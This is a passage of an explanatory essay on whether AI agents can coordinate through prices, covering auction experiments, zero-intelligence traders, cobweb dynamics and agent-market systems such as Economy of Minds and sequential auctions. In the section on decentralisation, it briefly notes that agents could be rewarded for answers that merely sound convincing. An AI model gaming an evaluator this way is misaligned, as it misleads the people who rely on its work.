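Under tâtonnement, nobody trades until the price reaches equilibrium, but in most real markets trading starts before then. In a continuous double auction, for example, any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an asking price at any moment, and a trade takes place as soon as someone accepts an offer. Each trade is final, even if the price later turns out to have been far from equilibrium.

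Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested such a market with students as traders. Each buyer got a card showing the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card showing the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The students called out offers for five to ten minutes and dropped out once they had made a deal. Then the market reopened for another period with the same cards. Smith knew all the cards, so he could calculate the price at which supply equalled demand and compare it with the prices the students agreed on.

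He measured the typical distance between the two as a percentage of the equilibrium price. In one test with an equilibrium price of about 3.43 dollars, this figure fell from 9.9 to 5.4 to 2.2 percent as students made 47 trades over three periods. In a graduate class in economic theory, it fell from 2.0 percent in the first period to 0.6 percent in the fourth.

Smith then gave the graduate class new buyers' cards that raised the equilibrium price from about 3.13 to 3.45 dollars. The first period after the change was erratic, with prices averaging 3.68 dollars and two sellers making sales even though their costs were above the new equilibrium price. By the second period the average had fallen to 3.52 dollars, and no seller with costs that high made a deal. Other groups adjusted more smoothly to a rise or fall in demand, so prices don't always overshoot.

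Some of Smith's markets settled slowly or away from equilibrium. In one, every seller would accept 4 dollars or less, and the equilibrium price was 10.75 dollars. The average price started at 5.29 dollars and took four periods to reach equilibrium. In another, all the sellers had the same minimum price of 3.10 dollars, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it even after demand fell. Smith later repeated that design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade, and by the third period every trade was at 3.10 dollars.

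Smith's 1962 article reports how close prices came to equilibrium and how many traders made deals that they would not have made at the equilibrium price. It gives no efficiency percentages, although Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, credits Smith's markets with near-full efficiency. The finding that prices approach equilibrium has held up well. Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive Market Behavior*, ran 104 such markets with more than 1,700 people and found that prices converged after a few periods, usually starting from levels that favoured buyers.

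Smith plotted his prices against the number of trades and called calendar time "quite irrelevant to market dynamics". Doubling the trades each person could make in a period worked about as well as doubling the number of periods. If that carries over to AI agents, the 47 trades that took the students between 15 and 30 minutes would take 47 seconds at one trade per second. This assumes that an agent learns as much from each trade as a student did.

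### Traders who bid at random

Perhaps the traders don't need to learn anything. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a double auction with programs that named random prices. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders. Business students traded for four minutes and the programs for 30 seconds. One type of program picked random whole-number prices from 1 to 200. The other did the same but never bid more than a unit was worth to it or asked for less than the unit cost. Neither type had any memory or took account of what the other traders were doing.

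Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' gains as a percentage of the largest gains possible. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages for their five markets, each with different supply and demand.

| Market | Random traders, no limit | Random traders, no losses allowed | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
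| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The programs that could not make a loss did about as well as people, and in the fifth market they did better. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the rules of the auction. The rules help because a buyer who values a unit at 150 bids anything up to 150, while one who values it at 60 never bids above 60. The first buyer is therefore much more likely to have the highest bid at any moment, although neither is trying to win.

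This would be good news for a population of AI agents, because crude bidding would be enough. Critics have since found that the random traders depend on several things.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat objected that the ban on losses describes sensible behaviour by the trader, not a rule of the market. An exchange can refuse a bid that exceeds the buyer's balance, but not one that exceeds what the good is worth to the buyer, because it doesn't know that value. The table shows that without the ban, efficiency in the fourth market falls by half. The objection seems right, and it matters for AI agents. An archive agent with 100 dollars in its account and a job worth 2.50 can bid 90 dollars without breaking any rule. Preventing this takes either good judgement by the agent or a limit built in by its developer, who then has to know what the job is worth.

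Gjerstad and Shachat also showed that the random traders' prices don't settle. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for a program with a little learning. That program used recent bids and asks to estimate how likely each offer was to be accepted, then made the offer with the highest expected gain. So the right traders may end up with the goods even when the price varies widely. That is good enough for allocating machines, but an agent that sees one of those prices learns little from it about scarcity, which Hayek wanted prices to convey.

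In the 1990s, Cliff and Bruten had already disputed the claim about prices. *Time Matters* (2021) recounts that random traders approach the equilibrium price only when supply and demand respond to price about equally strongly. They fail to do so, for instance, when all the sellers have the same cost. Cliff's remedy was a slightly more sophisticated program that raises or lowers its profit margin according to which offers other traders accept or reject. Markets of these programs behaved like human markets in all of Smith's original designs.

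Gode and Sunder's result also assumes that traders can bid many times. In their auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so traders who hadn't yet made a deal kept drawing new random prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, compared this with a market in which offers stay on the book and each trader gets a single chance. With 200 traders, average efficiency dropped from 91 to 50 percent. Cancelling only some of the offers gave most of the benefit. Random traders thus make up for their lack of intelligence with many attempts, which take little compute for a short program but more for a language model that reasons before each bid.

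More intelligent trading strategies can even make a market less efficient. Thirty trading programs competed in a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. The winner mostly waited while the others haggled, and stepped in when a bid and an ask came close together. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later simulations in which profitable strategies became more common, and markets became inefficient once most traders used this one. If every trader waits for another to name a price, there are no prices to exploit. Sunder (2023) is more cautious than the 1993 article, arguing in *The importance of structural rationality* that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but has little effect on others.

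When many buyers and sellers trade a single good, the auction's rules account for a surprising amount of the market's efficiency. But Ladley cites evidence that efficiency falls when traders who bid at random have to deal in several linked markets. An agent that needs both a database and the program that queries it has to trade in linked markets.

### Four delays

So far, "fast" has mostly meant few rounds or few trades. How long that takes in hours depends on four separate delays.

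A person needs seconds or minutes to decide what to bid, and a simple program needs a tiny fraction of a second. A language model is in between, and takes longer if it has to work out how much a task is worth to its owner. It could avoid this delay by setting a limit price once and leaving the bidding to a simple program. Faster or better bidders don't necessarily make the whole market more efficient. When Das and colleagues put programs and people in the same double auctions, the programs made about 20 percent more profit than the people, but the auctions were about as efficient as those in earlier research.

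**Clearing.** An exchange needs time to match bids with offers. On stock exchanges this delay is tiny. Aldridge cites London Stock Exchange measurements in which races between traders to reach the same offer last microseconds. Some exchanges instead collect orders and clear them at intervals, so an order waits half an interval on average. Taiwan's exchange shortened its interval from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. The switch made prices markedly more efficient for small and medium-sized companies but hardly for large ones.

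After agents agree on a price, the seller may still have to wait for the money. Shares sold in the United States, for example, settle one business day after the trade. An agent can't spend money it hasn't received, so delays add up along a chain of work. Suppose five payments pass down a chain, each transfer takes a day, and each agent can pay its supplier only after its own customer has paid. The last supplier waits five days, even if all the agents agreed on their prices within a second. Credit or faster payment systems can remove most of this delay.

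A higher price can move existing machines to the agents that need them most, but adding machines requires building a data centre, which takes time. Smith's main experiments left out this delay, since sellers bore no cost until they made a sale. In a pilot experiment, he had sellers decide at the start of each period whether to produce, and those who produced but failed to sell lost the whole cost. Prices fell during the first period as sellers tried to sell what they had made. The market then approached its equilibrium of $4.50 more slowly than the other markets, while the quantity produced went from 13 units to 15, then 14, and finally 12.

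### When supply comes late

Late supply can do more than slow a market down. Economists show this with the cobweb model, in which sellers decide how much to produce from the last price they saw, and the goods arrive one period later. Take the same market as before, where buyers want 120 − 8p machines and sellers offer 12p, but suppose that new machines now take a season to install. Within each season the market clears instantly, so that

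120 − 8p(t) = 12p(t−1), or p(t) = 15 − 1.5p(t−1)

The equilibrium is still 6 dollars. Suppose a passing disturbance raises the price to 7 dollars for one season. Owners install 84 machines for the next season, and buyers will take that many only at 4.50 dollars. The owners then cut back to 54 machines, and the price jumps to 8.25 dollars. The next two seasons bring 99 machines at 2.63 dollars and about 32 machines at 11.06 dollars. Every season multiplies the gap between the price and the equilibrium by −1.5, although the buyers' wants and the sellers' costs have not changed since the first disturbance.

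Faster trading can't help, since the market already clears instantly each season. The swings grow because sellers respond to price more strongly than buyers do (12 machines per dollar against 8). If buyers responded more strongly than sellers, the swings would die out.

Better forecasts do help. If the owners plan for the average of their previous forecast and the latest price, instead of the latest price alone, the error in their forecast is multiplied by −0.25 each season and the market settles quickly. Owners who understood the whole market would expect a price of 6 dollars, and the market would settle there at once. They might get such a forecast from a market for later delivery, from which the archive agents could have learned how long the shortage would last. AI agents could therefore stabilise a market like this by predicting well, but if they all extrapolate from the latest price,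 they will reproduce the cobweb however fast they are.

### Which delays faster agents would shorten

Faster AI agents would help prices settle sooner, in markets where prices settle at all, mainly by computing bids more quickly. Electronic exchanges already clear so quickly that there is little time left to save. Faster agents wouldn't speed up payment, which depends on banks and payment systems.

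How quickly production responds to a price change depends on what the agents are trading. If they are trading work done by AI agents, such as software tests or translations, faster agents also produce it faster, and a price rise can increase supply within minutes as long as there are free machines to run on. Once those machines are all in use, supply is limited by the number of machines, and adding more requires chips, buildings and electricity.

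In the outage, agents that answered each new price within two seconds would have moved the exchange's price from 2 to 3 dollars in four seconds, while people who took five minutes per round would have needed ten minutes. The 750 remaining machines would have gone to the most urgent jobs almost immediately. If the repairs took two weeks, the archive agents would still have waited two weeks for the other 250 machines.

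## How can AI agents divide up a task by auction?

The markets described so far traded things that already existed, such as machine-hours. Work is harder to trade because much of it depends on earlier work. For example, an agent that writes a program may not know who will test it or what the tests are worth. In some auction systems, an agent announces a piece of work and collects bids from others that could do it. In others, agents bid for the right to take the next step, and the winner pays the agent whose work it takes over.

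### Contracts, artificial economies and bucket brigades

Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes a way for a network of processors to hand out work without a permanent controller. A processor with a task broadcasts an announcement, briefly describing the task and stating who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The processor that made the announcement, called the manager, then awards the contract to the most suitable bidder. The winner may split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. Any processor can be a manager or a bidder, so who manages whom changes from one contract to the next.

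Reid Smith's example was a network that maps vehicle traffic. The managers had computing power but no sensors, and each needed a good mix of sensors spread over its area. The sensors favored the nearest manager, to avoid communication problems. Each sensor's bid gave its position and equipment but no price. Smith doubted that a single number could rank tasks, since processors may disagree about which tasks are important and importance may have more than one dimension.

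The contract net is an auction in which prices are optional. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, notes that the standard protocol doesn't specify how much an agent should bid, and suggests it bid its marginal cost, which is the amount the new task would add to the total cost of its tasks. An agent that is already writing a program's login module would bid low for the related account module. Marginal cost reflects how a new task relates to work the agent has already won, but not to work it might win later. A selfish agent can also bid on many tasks and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 Sandholm and Lesser extended the protocol so that a contractor that backs out pays a penalty fixed in advance.

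Prices became central in 1993, when *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* proposed solving allocation problems by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy. Wellman's system, WALRAS, runs a separate auction for each good. Each agent submits a bid to each auction stating how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming that all other prices stay the same. Agents don't need to know that other agents exist. The auction posts the price that clears its market, and agents revise any bids that depended on the old price. The economy reaches equilibrium when no agent has a bid left to revise.

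WALRAS is guaranteed to converge when goods are gross substitutes, as is tâtonnement. Complements can violate this condition, and the parts of a program are often complements. The designer also has to define every good before trading starts, which is hard when nobody yet knows what steps a task will need.

In John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1985, simple agents bid for the right to act on the current state of a problem, so the method doesn't require a list of steps. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The last agent receives the final reward, but earlier agents have already received a share through these payments. Holland's rule addresses the credit assignment problem of telling which of many steps deserve credit for a final result. In the 1990s Eric Baum built on it in a program called the Hayek machine, which removed agents that went broke and introduced new ones.

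Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) trace this history in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. Baum had observed that an agent's best bid equals the value of letting it act, but Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that the bidding rules in these early systems would lead the agents to the best result for the group.

### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds* (June 2026), Qi, Su and colleagues generalised the Hayek machine to language models. All the agents in a population use the same model, which training never changes. The agents differ in their prompts, their bids and how much money they have. Each prompt contains a wake-up condition, which describes the situations in which the agent should act, and instructions for what to do.

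A task proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent checks the current state of the task against its wake-up condition, and the model answers yes or no.
2. Of the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the house, which is the system's own account.
4. These steps repeat until the task is finished, no agent wakes up, or the system reaches a limit on the number of steps. The last agent to act receives the reward.

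Between tasks the system periodically charges every agent rent, so an agent that never acts eventually runs out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones in two ways. In "exploitation", it copies a wealthy agent's prompt with small changes. In "exploration", it rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct what went wrong.

The first time a new agent wakes up, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so every new agent gets at least one chance to act. The bid never changes after that. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model name the bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system, but the fixed bids worked best. They note that this agrees with Baum's finding that adaptive bids can inflate into speculative bubbles.

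### An episode with and without a reward

Suppose three agents answer a question about a company's accounts. A searcher bids 2 dollars and finds the documents, an extractor bids 5 dollars and pulls out the figures, and a writer bids 8 dollars and composes the answer. A correct answer earns 10 dollars.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
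|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2 to the house | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Extractor | 5 to the searcher | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Writer | 8 to the extractor | nothing | 2 | −8 |

If the answer is right, the three profits add up to 8 dollars, which is the reward minus the 2 dollars paid to the house. If it is wrong, the writer loses 8 dollars and the others keep their gains, even if the searcher caused the error by finding the wrong document.

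Over many tasks, the losses from bad work can move back to the agents that caused it. Writers that buy bad figures go bankrupt, and those that ignore them survive. An extractor that produces bad figures then finds no buyer and loses its 5 dollars, so extractors that accept bad documents start to go bankrupt too. Eventually the searcher that finds those documents also has no buyer. This works only if agents can recognise bad work. An agent can keep earning money from a mistake that looks like good work.

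The training procedure reduces the unfairness slightly. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, resets the other agents' money to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. The searcher and extractor therefore profit from a failure only if the writer has enough money to cover its loss. Suppose the writer starts with 20 dollars, and two failures leave it with 4 dollars while the searcher and extractor gain 6 dollars each. If a third failure bankrupts the writer, the other two lose their gains from that attempt but keep the earlier 6 dollars.

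Although each agent's bid is fixed, competition can move the highest bid toward the average reward for doing the task. A writer that bids $8 for a $10 reward breaks even if it succeeds 80 percent of the time. If it succeeds 70 percent of the time, it loses an average of $1 per task and eventually disappears. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time, it gains an average of $1.50, so the system is likely to copy it. The copy bids slightly more than $8 and takes over the work. Further copies raise the bid toward $9.50, where the average profit is zero.

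Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the highest surviving bid ends up within one newcomer's premium of the best possible agent's value. They assume that an agent's average payoff stays constant over time, which is doubtful because most agents earn their money from the next agent's bid, and that bid changes as the population does. They also assume that whenever bids are too low, the system has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent. Rewriting prompts may never produce such an agent, so this assumes much of what the training is supposed to achieve.

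### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five tasks. They restricted the agents in the market, for example by giving each only one tool or a short output limit, and compared them mostly with single agents that had no such restrictions.

| Task | Market, average | Market, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 for one full agent |
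| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 for one full agent, 50.0 for a debate among restricted agents |
| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | average 1.8 and best 5.0 for full agents that share experience |
| Chip design, energy use times delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | not separated | 43.1 for one full agent, 80.2 for a specialised program |
| Cloud data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 for a single coding agent that evolves programs |

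The mathematics result is weaker than it first appears. Qi and colleagues report that the market raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, above the officially reported 51.9 percent for one full agent. But in their ablations, which are tests that change or remove parts of the system, 57.0 is the best run and the average is 43.9, which is 8 points below the single agent. The average is still a large improvement on 15.9 percent for agents that could write only 64 to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. With Gemma-2-9B, the market scored 45.1 percent against 44.3 for the full agent, a lead of less than one point, and 45.1 may be a best run rather than an average.

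The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each. On the financial questions, the market's headline score was 60 percent, but it averaged 52.5 percent in the ablations, only one and a half questions better than the single agent. On the scientific questions, the best score was 20 percent, or four correct answers.

In the chip-design task, agents had to map 24 neural-network operations onto a chip so that the operations used little energy and time. The specialised program scored 80.2 (lower is better), one full agent scored 43.1, and the market scored 39.3, so most of the improvement came from using a language model at all.

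The cloud task, writing a program that moves data cheaply between data centres, gives better evidence for the market. Qi and colleagues describe 673 as the average of three attempts in one place and as the best cost in another, but both 673 and 657 are well below 930. The market also needed only 30 rounds, compared with 300 for the single coding agent. When the researchers ran the restricted agents once per round without market selection and kept the best result, the cost was 999, so having many agents and many attempts doesn't explain the improvement.

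The financial ablations suggest that the auction itself contributed relatively little. Average accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent without the auction, to 33.5 percent without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 percent without rewritten versions of failed ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from revising the prompts. The market still helps with this, because agents' profits and losses determine which prompts the system copies and which it rewrites. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh) similarly uses profits and losses to evolve agents that prove theorems, though its results are preliminary.

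Qi and colleagues also checked whether one agent with every tool would take over the market in the financial task. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks but soon fell back to a single copy, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. In the scientific task, however, the work became more concentrated. Descendants of a single agent handled nine of the eleven successful training episodes, after their prompts had come to include checks that separate agents used to perform. A market can therefore end up dividing a task less than its designers originally did.

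### Second-price auctions and clones

In Economy of Minds, the system sets the bids. Chang and colleagues had earlier asked what rules would lead selfish agents that learn their own bids to choose the sequence of actions that is best for the group.

In one auction model, each agent can perform one kind of action. At every step the agents bid for the right to act, and the winner changes the state of the task and sells the result at the next step. An agent's right bid is the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. If every agent bids this way, the highest bidder is always the best one to act.

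To encourage such bids, Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction an agent then does best to bid its true value, as under the VCG mechanism. In a chain of auctions, leaving aside the discount for later payments, the winner's profit is

profit = reward now + highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

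The seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so somebody has to supply the difference, and the winner can bid far too much without paying more. In one example from Chang and colleagues, one agent values acting at 1 dollar and another at 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid, because the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 dollars to win. The worse agent therefore acts, and the seller receives 100 dollars for something worth at most 2. They call inflated payments like this a market bubble.

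They solve this by giving every agent at least one clone with the same abilities. An agent and its clone have the same value and, in equilibrium, make the same bid, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal. The buyer then pays exactly what the seller receives, and an agent that bids too little loses to its clone. Chang and colleagues prove that when all agents bid their true values, their bids form a Nash equilibrium and produce the best possible sequence of actions. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find this equilibrium, and other equilibria may exist.

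A test of the idea used a row of states numbered 0 to 5. The group started at state 0 and earned 0.8 only if it reached state 5 within 20 steps, so the earlier agents depended on payments from later ones. Without clones, none of the groups learned the best route. In some, bids for the early steps shrank almost to zero, and in others the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. Groups with clones did better, and they learned fastest when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received the same amount.

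In a harder test, the agents had to choose two image transformations in a row so that a classifier could recognise a distorted digit. They received a reward of 1 for a correct classification and 0 otherwise, and averaged 0.933. All of these agents were small neural networks that learned how to bid, with their actions fixed in advance. They were much simpler than language models, which might do the same job well one time and badly another.

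### Why clones earn nothing and a lone bidder breaks the chain

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (October 2026), but objected to the clones because they leave winning agents with no profit. In the accounts example, suppose success is certain and each agent spends 1 dollar on computing. The writer can earn 10 dollars, so the extracted figures are worth 9 dollars to it and to its clone, and both bid 9. The extractor receives 9 and spends 1 on computing, so it and its clone bid 8. The searcher and its clone bid 7 for the same reason. Each winner therefore spends as much as it receives.

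The customer benefits from this, because it offers 10 dollars and, if it also receives the searcher's 7, pays only the 3 dollars that the computing cost. But a company that owns an agent gains nothing by entering it in such a market, and loses money if anything goes wrong. Nor would it want to create a clone, since the clone would compete away the original's profit. Gemp and colleagues conclude that real markets won't contain perfect clones, but their argument applies to markets with many owners. A company that owns the whole population can make as many clones as it likes, and doesn't care whether the agents' accounts show a profit as long as the work gets done.

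A market also fails when too few buyers compete. If only one agent can use the extracted figures, it can buy them for almost nothing. The extractor then can't cover its computing costs, and once it leaves, the searcher has no buyer.

Gemp and colleagues compared three auction types. The table shows what happens in each when the two highest bids are $9 and $6, and when the agent that bid $9 has no rival.

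| Auction | With bids of 9 and 6 | With only one bidder |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, as in the bucket brigade | Buyer pays 9, seller receives 9 | The bidder learns to offer almost nothing |
| Second-price | Buyer pays 6, seller receives 9, platform adds 3 | Buyer pays 0, seller receives 9, platform pays it all |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Buyer pays 6, seller receives 6 | Buyer pays 0, seller receives 0 |

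They tested these auctions on an artificial translation task in which each agent could translate between two languages and a finished translation earned 1 dollar. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents. With one agent for each pair of languages, the Spanish-to-English agent had no competitor. In the first-price and credit-conserving auctions, that agent paid almost nothing, the French-to-Spanish agent went bankrupt, and the failure spread until the market collapsed. In the second-price auction, the market could continue only if the platform paid 88 cents at the Spanish step.

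The market recovered when several agents with somewhat different costs competed for each pair of languages, and success rates rose in all three auctions. In the first-price auction, two of the four methods for learning to bid worked well with two agents per pair, and all four worked well with four agents. Thompson sampling, one of the weaker methods, picks a random bid around its estimate of the bid needed to win. Even with a perfect estimate, it bids too low half the time, which often breaks the chain when there are few competitors.

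Economy of Minds may have a related weakness. If the only writer goes bankrupt and its replacement has no competitors, the rule for new bids sets the replacement's bid near zero. The extractor would then pay 5 dollars for documents and get almost nothing for its figures.

### What first-price markets achieved

Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions for their experiments with language models because these auctions need no subsidy and pass more money back along the chain. They did not compare the three auction types in those experiments, so the evidence for this choice comes from the translation task.

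In a first-price auction, an agent that bids the full amount an item is worth to it makes no profit. If the figures are worth 9 dollars to the writer and its closest rival bids 6, the writer would do best to bid slightly more than 6 and keep almost 3 dollars. An agent therefore has to learn both the item's value to it and how far below that value to bid. The value is the next winning bid the agent expects to receive minus its own computing cost. Mirror descent, the most successful method in two of the three language-model tests, multiplies this value by a fraction that it lowers after every win and raises after every loss.

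In Gemp and colleagues' system, a small neural network makes the bids and the language model only does the work. They separated the two because language models are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success. According to *MarketBench* (2026), auctions work when agents can estimate these accurately.

In the first test, News Market, agents answered questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies, so the model couldn't rely on memorised facts. The evidence was spread across four databases. Two agents with different search styles competed to search each database, and a sales agent wrote the answer. In the second test, HotpotQA, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. Ten agents could each read one paragraph, and three others competed to answer. The table compares these markets with single agents that searched and answered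 on their own. All the market agents used the small model.

| System | News Market: correct | News Market: cost per task | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model (Gemini-3.5-flash-lite) | 48.4% | 0.035 cents | 84.8% | 0.042 cents |
| One agent, larger model (Gemini-3.1-pro-preview) | 78.8% | 1.060 cents | 91.2% | 1.677 cents |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 cents | 85.0% | 0.344 cents |
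| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 cents | 58.0% | 0.292 cents |

On News Market, the mirror-descent market was 25 points more accurate than a single agent with the same model, at about three times the cost. A single agent with the larger model was another 5 points more accurate but cost ten times as much as the market. This is a good result, though only the market had practised on the task.

On HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than one small agent and cost eight times as much. Almost all of the market's cost came from a central assessor, a language model that reads the state of the task at each step and rates how useful each agent would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Excluding the assessor, the market's agents cost 0.019 cents per task, less than half as much as the single agent. But they relied on its scores to bid, so leaving it out understates the market's cost.

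How agents learned to bid made a larger difference than the choice between a market and a single agent. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, favours actions with better results than usual. As competition grew, agents had to bid more and their profits shrank. Even a successful higher bid then earned less than usual, so agents trained with PPO learned to bid too little.

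PPO worked better in a third test, Omni-MATH, where the agents had to decide how much effort to spend on difficult mathematics problems. Some agents proposed a solution, others checked or improved it, and a submitter could end work on the problem by outbidding the others for the right to hand it in. The market solved 74.83 percent of the problems with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem. A central controller prompted with instructions on when to stop solved 72.59 percent with 0.24 improvements. A single attempt without checking solved 69.17 percent, and two compulsory improvements raised this only to 71.80 percent. The market's lead over the controller was small but statistically significant. The count of improvements leaves out the work done by the central assessor and in checking solutions, so it doesn't show which system used less computation.

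### How decentralised are these systems?

In all these systems, agents need little information about one another. A writer in Economy of Minds doesn't need to know who found the documents or why. In the Omni-MATH test, the agents' bids determined when to stop, which an orchestrator would normally decide. But the designers still made many of the important decisions.

The designers decided what counts as success. A bucket brigade passes a reward back along a chain of agents, but it doesn't check whether the reward was deserved. The mathematics problems had known answers, and the chip designs could be tested in a simulator. A company that wants a market strategy from its agents has no such test, and if its evaluator gives higher scores to answers that merely sound convincing, the market will reward the agents that write them.

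The designers also wrote the first agents' prompts and chose the rent, population size and maximum number of steps. These settings affect the results. In the mathematics ablations, raising rent tenfold, or multiplying the reward by 0.2 or by 4, reduced average accuracy from 43.9 percent to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent. Nobody told the agents who should act when, but the researchers had to find settings under which the agents would work that out.

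Economy of Minds also stops being much of a market once training ends. During testing, the system freezes the prompts and bids, and no money changes hands. The agent with the highest bid still acts, but the bids now only rank the agents. A central program could do the same job by going down a list of agents in order of priority and activating the first one that wakes up. Gemp and colleagues similarly argue that the agents in Economy of Minds are not economic actors because they don't adjust their behaviour to earn more. Gemp and colleagues' own agents do, but they depend on a central assessor to tell them when they would be useful.

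Checking the wake-up conditions also takes computation. In Qi and colleagues' system, every agent checks the current state at every step, so 20 agents make 200 checks to choose 10 actions over 10 steps. The number of checks grows with the number of agents, as does an orchestrator's work, which is why Qi and colleagues argue that an orchestrator becomes overloaded. The agents can run their checks at the same time, so the checks need not take long, but they still cost money to run.

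The *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) leaves even more to the centre. A task centre collects bids from model providers, assigns each query and pays only after evaluating the answer, so only the bidding is decentralised. Design choices like these may be hard to reverse. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) warn that developers are building the first markets for AI agents ad hoc, even though early design choices tend to lock in. They built Diagon, a programmable market system, to help designers choose the rules.

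An open market would let outside owners add agents, set their own bids and leave when they lost money. In Economy of Minds, the system creates every agent and sets its bid, so outside owners can't take part this way. The auctions of Gemp and colleagues come closer to an open market, since agents with different owners could learn their own bids, but someone would still have to run the auctions, judge the finished work and provide the reward.

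Auctioning one step at a time also limits how much work a large population can do. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that their design rules out parallel work, and the agents in Economy of Minds take turns too. If 1,000 agents compete to act on one task, the other 999 are idle while the winner works. In Reid Smith's contract net, a contractor can split its task and hand the parts to several others at once, but it must first work out which parts don't depend on each other.

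## How well do today's AI agents coordinate through prices?

When language-model agents trade badly, the cause may be the agents or the market's rules. A better model may make better bids, but it still can't complete a trade that the rules prevent. Most experiments report a single score that combines both kinds of loss. For some of them, though, one can calculate how well perfect traders would have done under the same rules, and so how much of the loss better agents could recover.

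### Agents with no exchange

In a blog essay, Imas and Krishnan describe a simulation that tested whether AI agents need money. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. It succeeded if it obtained the good it wanted.

Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 percent. Barter is difficult because two traders rarely want each other's goods. Suppose A has memory and wants storage, B has storage and wants processor time, and C has processor time and wants memory. No single trade can satisfy both sides. To get storage, A has to give C memory in exchange for processor time it doesn't want, then trade the processor time to B. In larger groups these chains can be longer and harder to find.

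A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped a little, but the IOUs never became money, even though in conversation the models could identify a common currency as the sensible solution. When Imas and Krishnan supplied an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent achieved its goal, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

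In a run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23. The run is evidence that a common unit and a central place to trade help agents coordinate, but it doesn't show whether prices can adjust to scarcity, because prices stayed fixed. The planner's poor result is also weak evidence against planning. The exchange satisfied everyone, so a planner that knew what each agent had and wanted could have done the same by matching the two lists.

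In Imas and Krishnan's other simulation, from *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, customers look for contractors. Six hidden weights represent each customer's preferences, and a match forms only if both sides value it enough. In a small market AI helped, because a language model that read customers' own descriptions inferred their preferences better than a standard form did. But when every customer had an agent that could write to contractors, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent. If those figures share a baseline, contractors who had answered 48 of 100 requests now answered 10 of 500.

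Adding an exchange with prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Customers could show how strongly they wanted a match, and they no longer had to write to every contractor. A limit on messages might have achieved part of this without prices, but the simulation didn't include that comparison.

Both simulations are small, and Imas and Krishnan published them informally, as essays with code. The essay on barter describes its models only as state of the art. Two better-controlled studies from 2026 tested the related claim that agents do better under central rules than when negotiating in pairs.

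### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders constant and changed only the rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades with gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in total. The rules were:

- **Call market.** Everyone submits a sealed order, and the exchange matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
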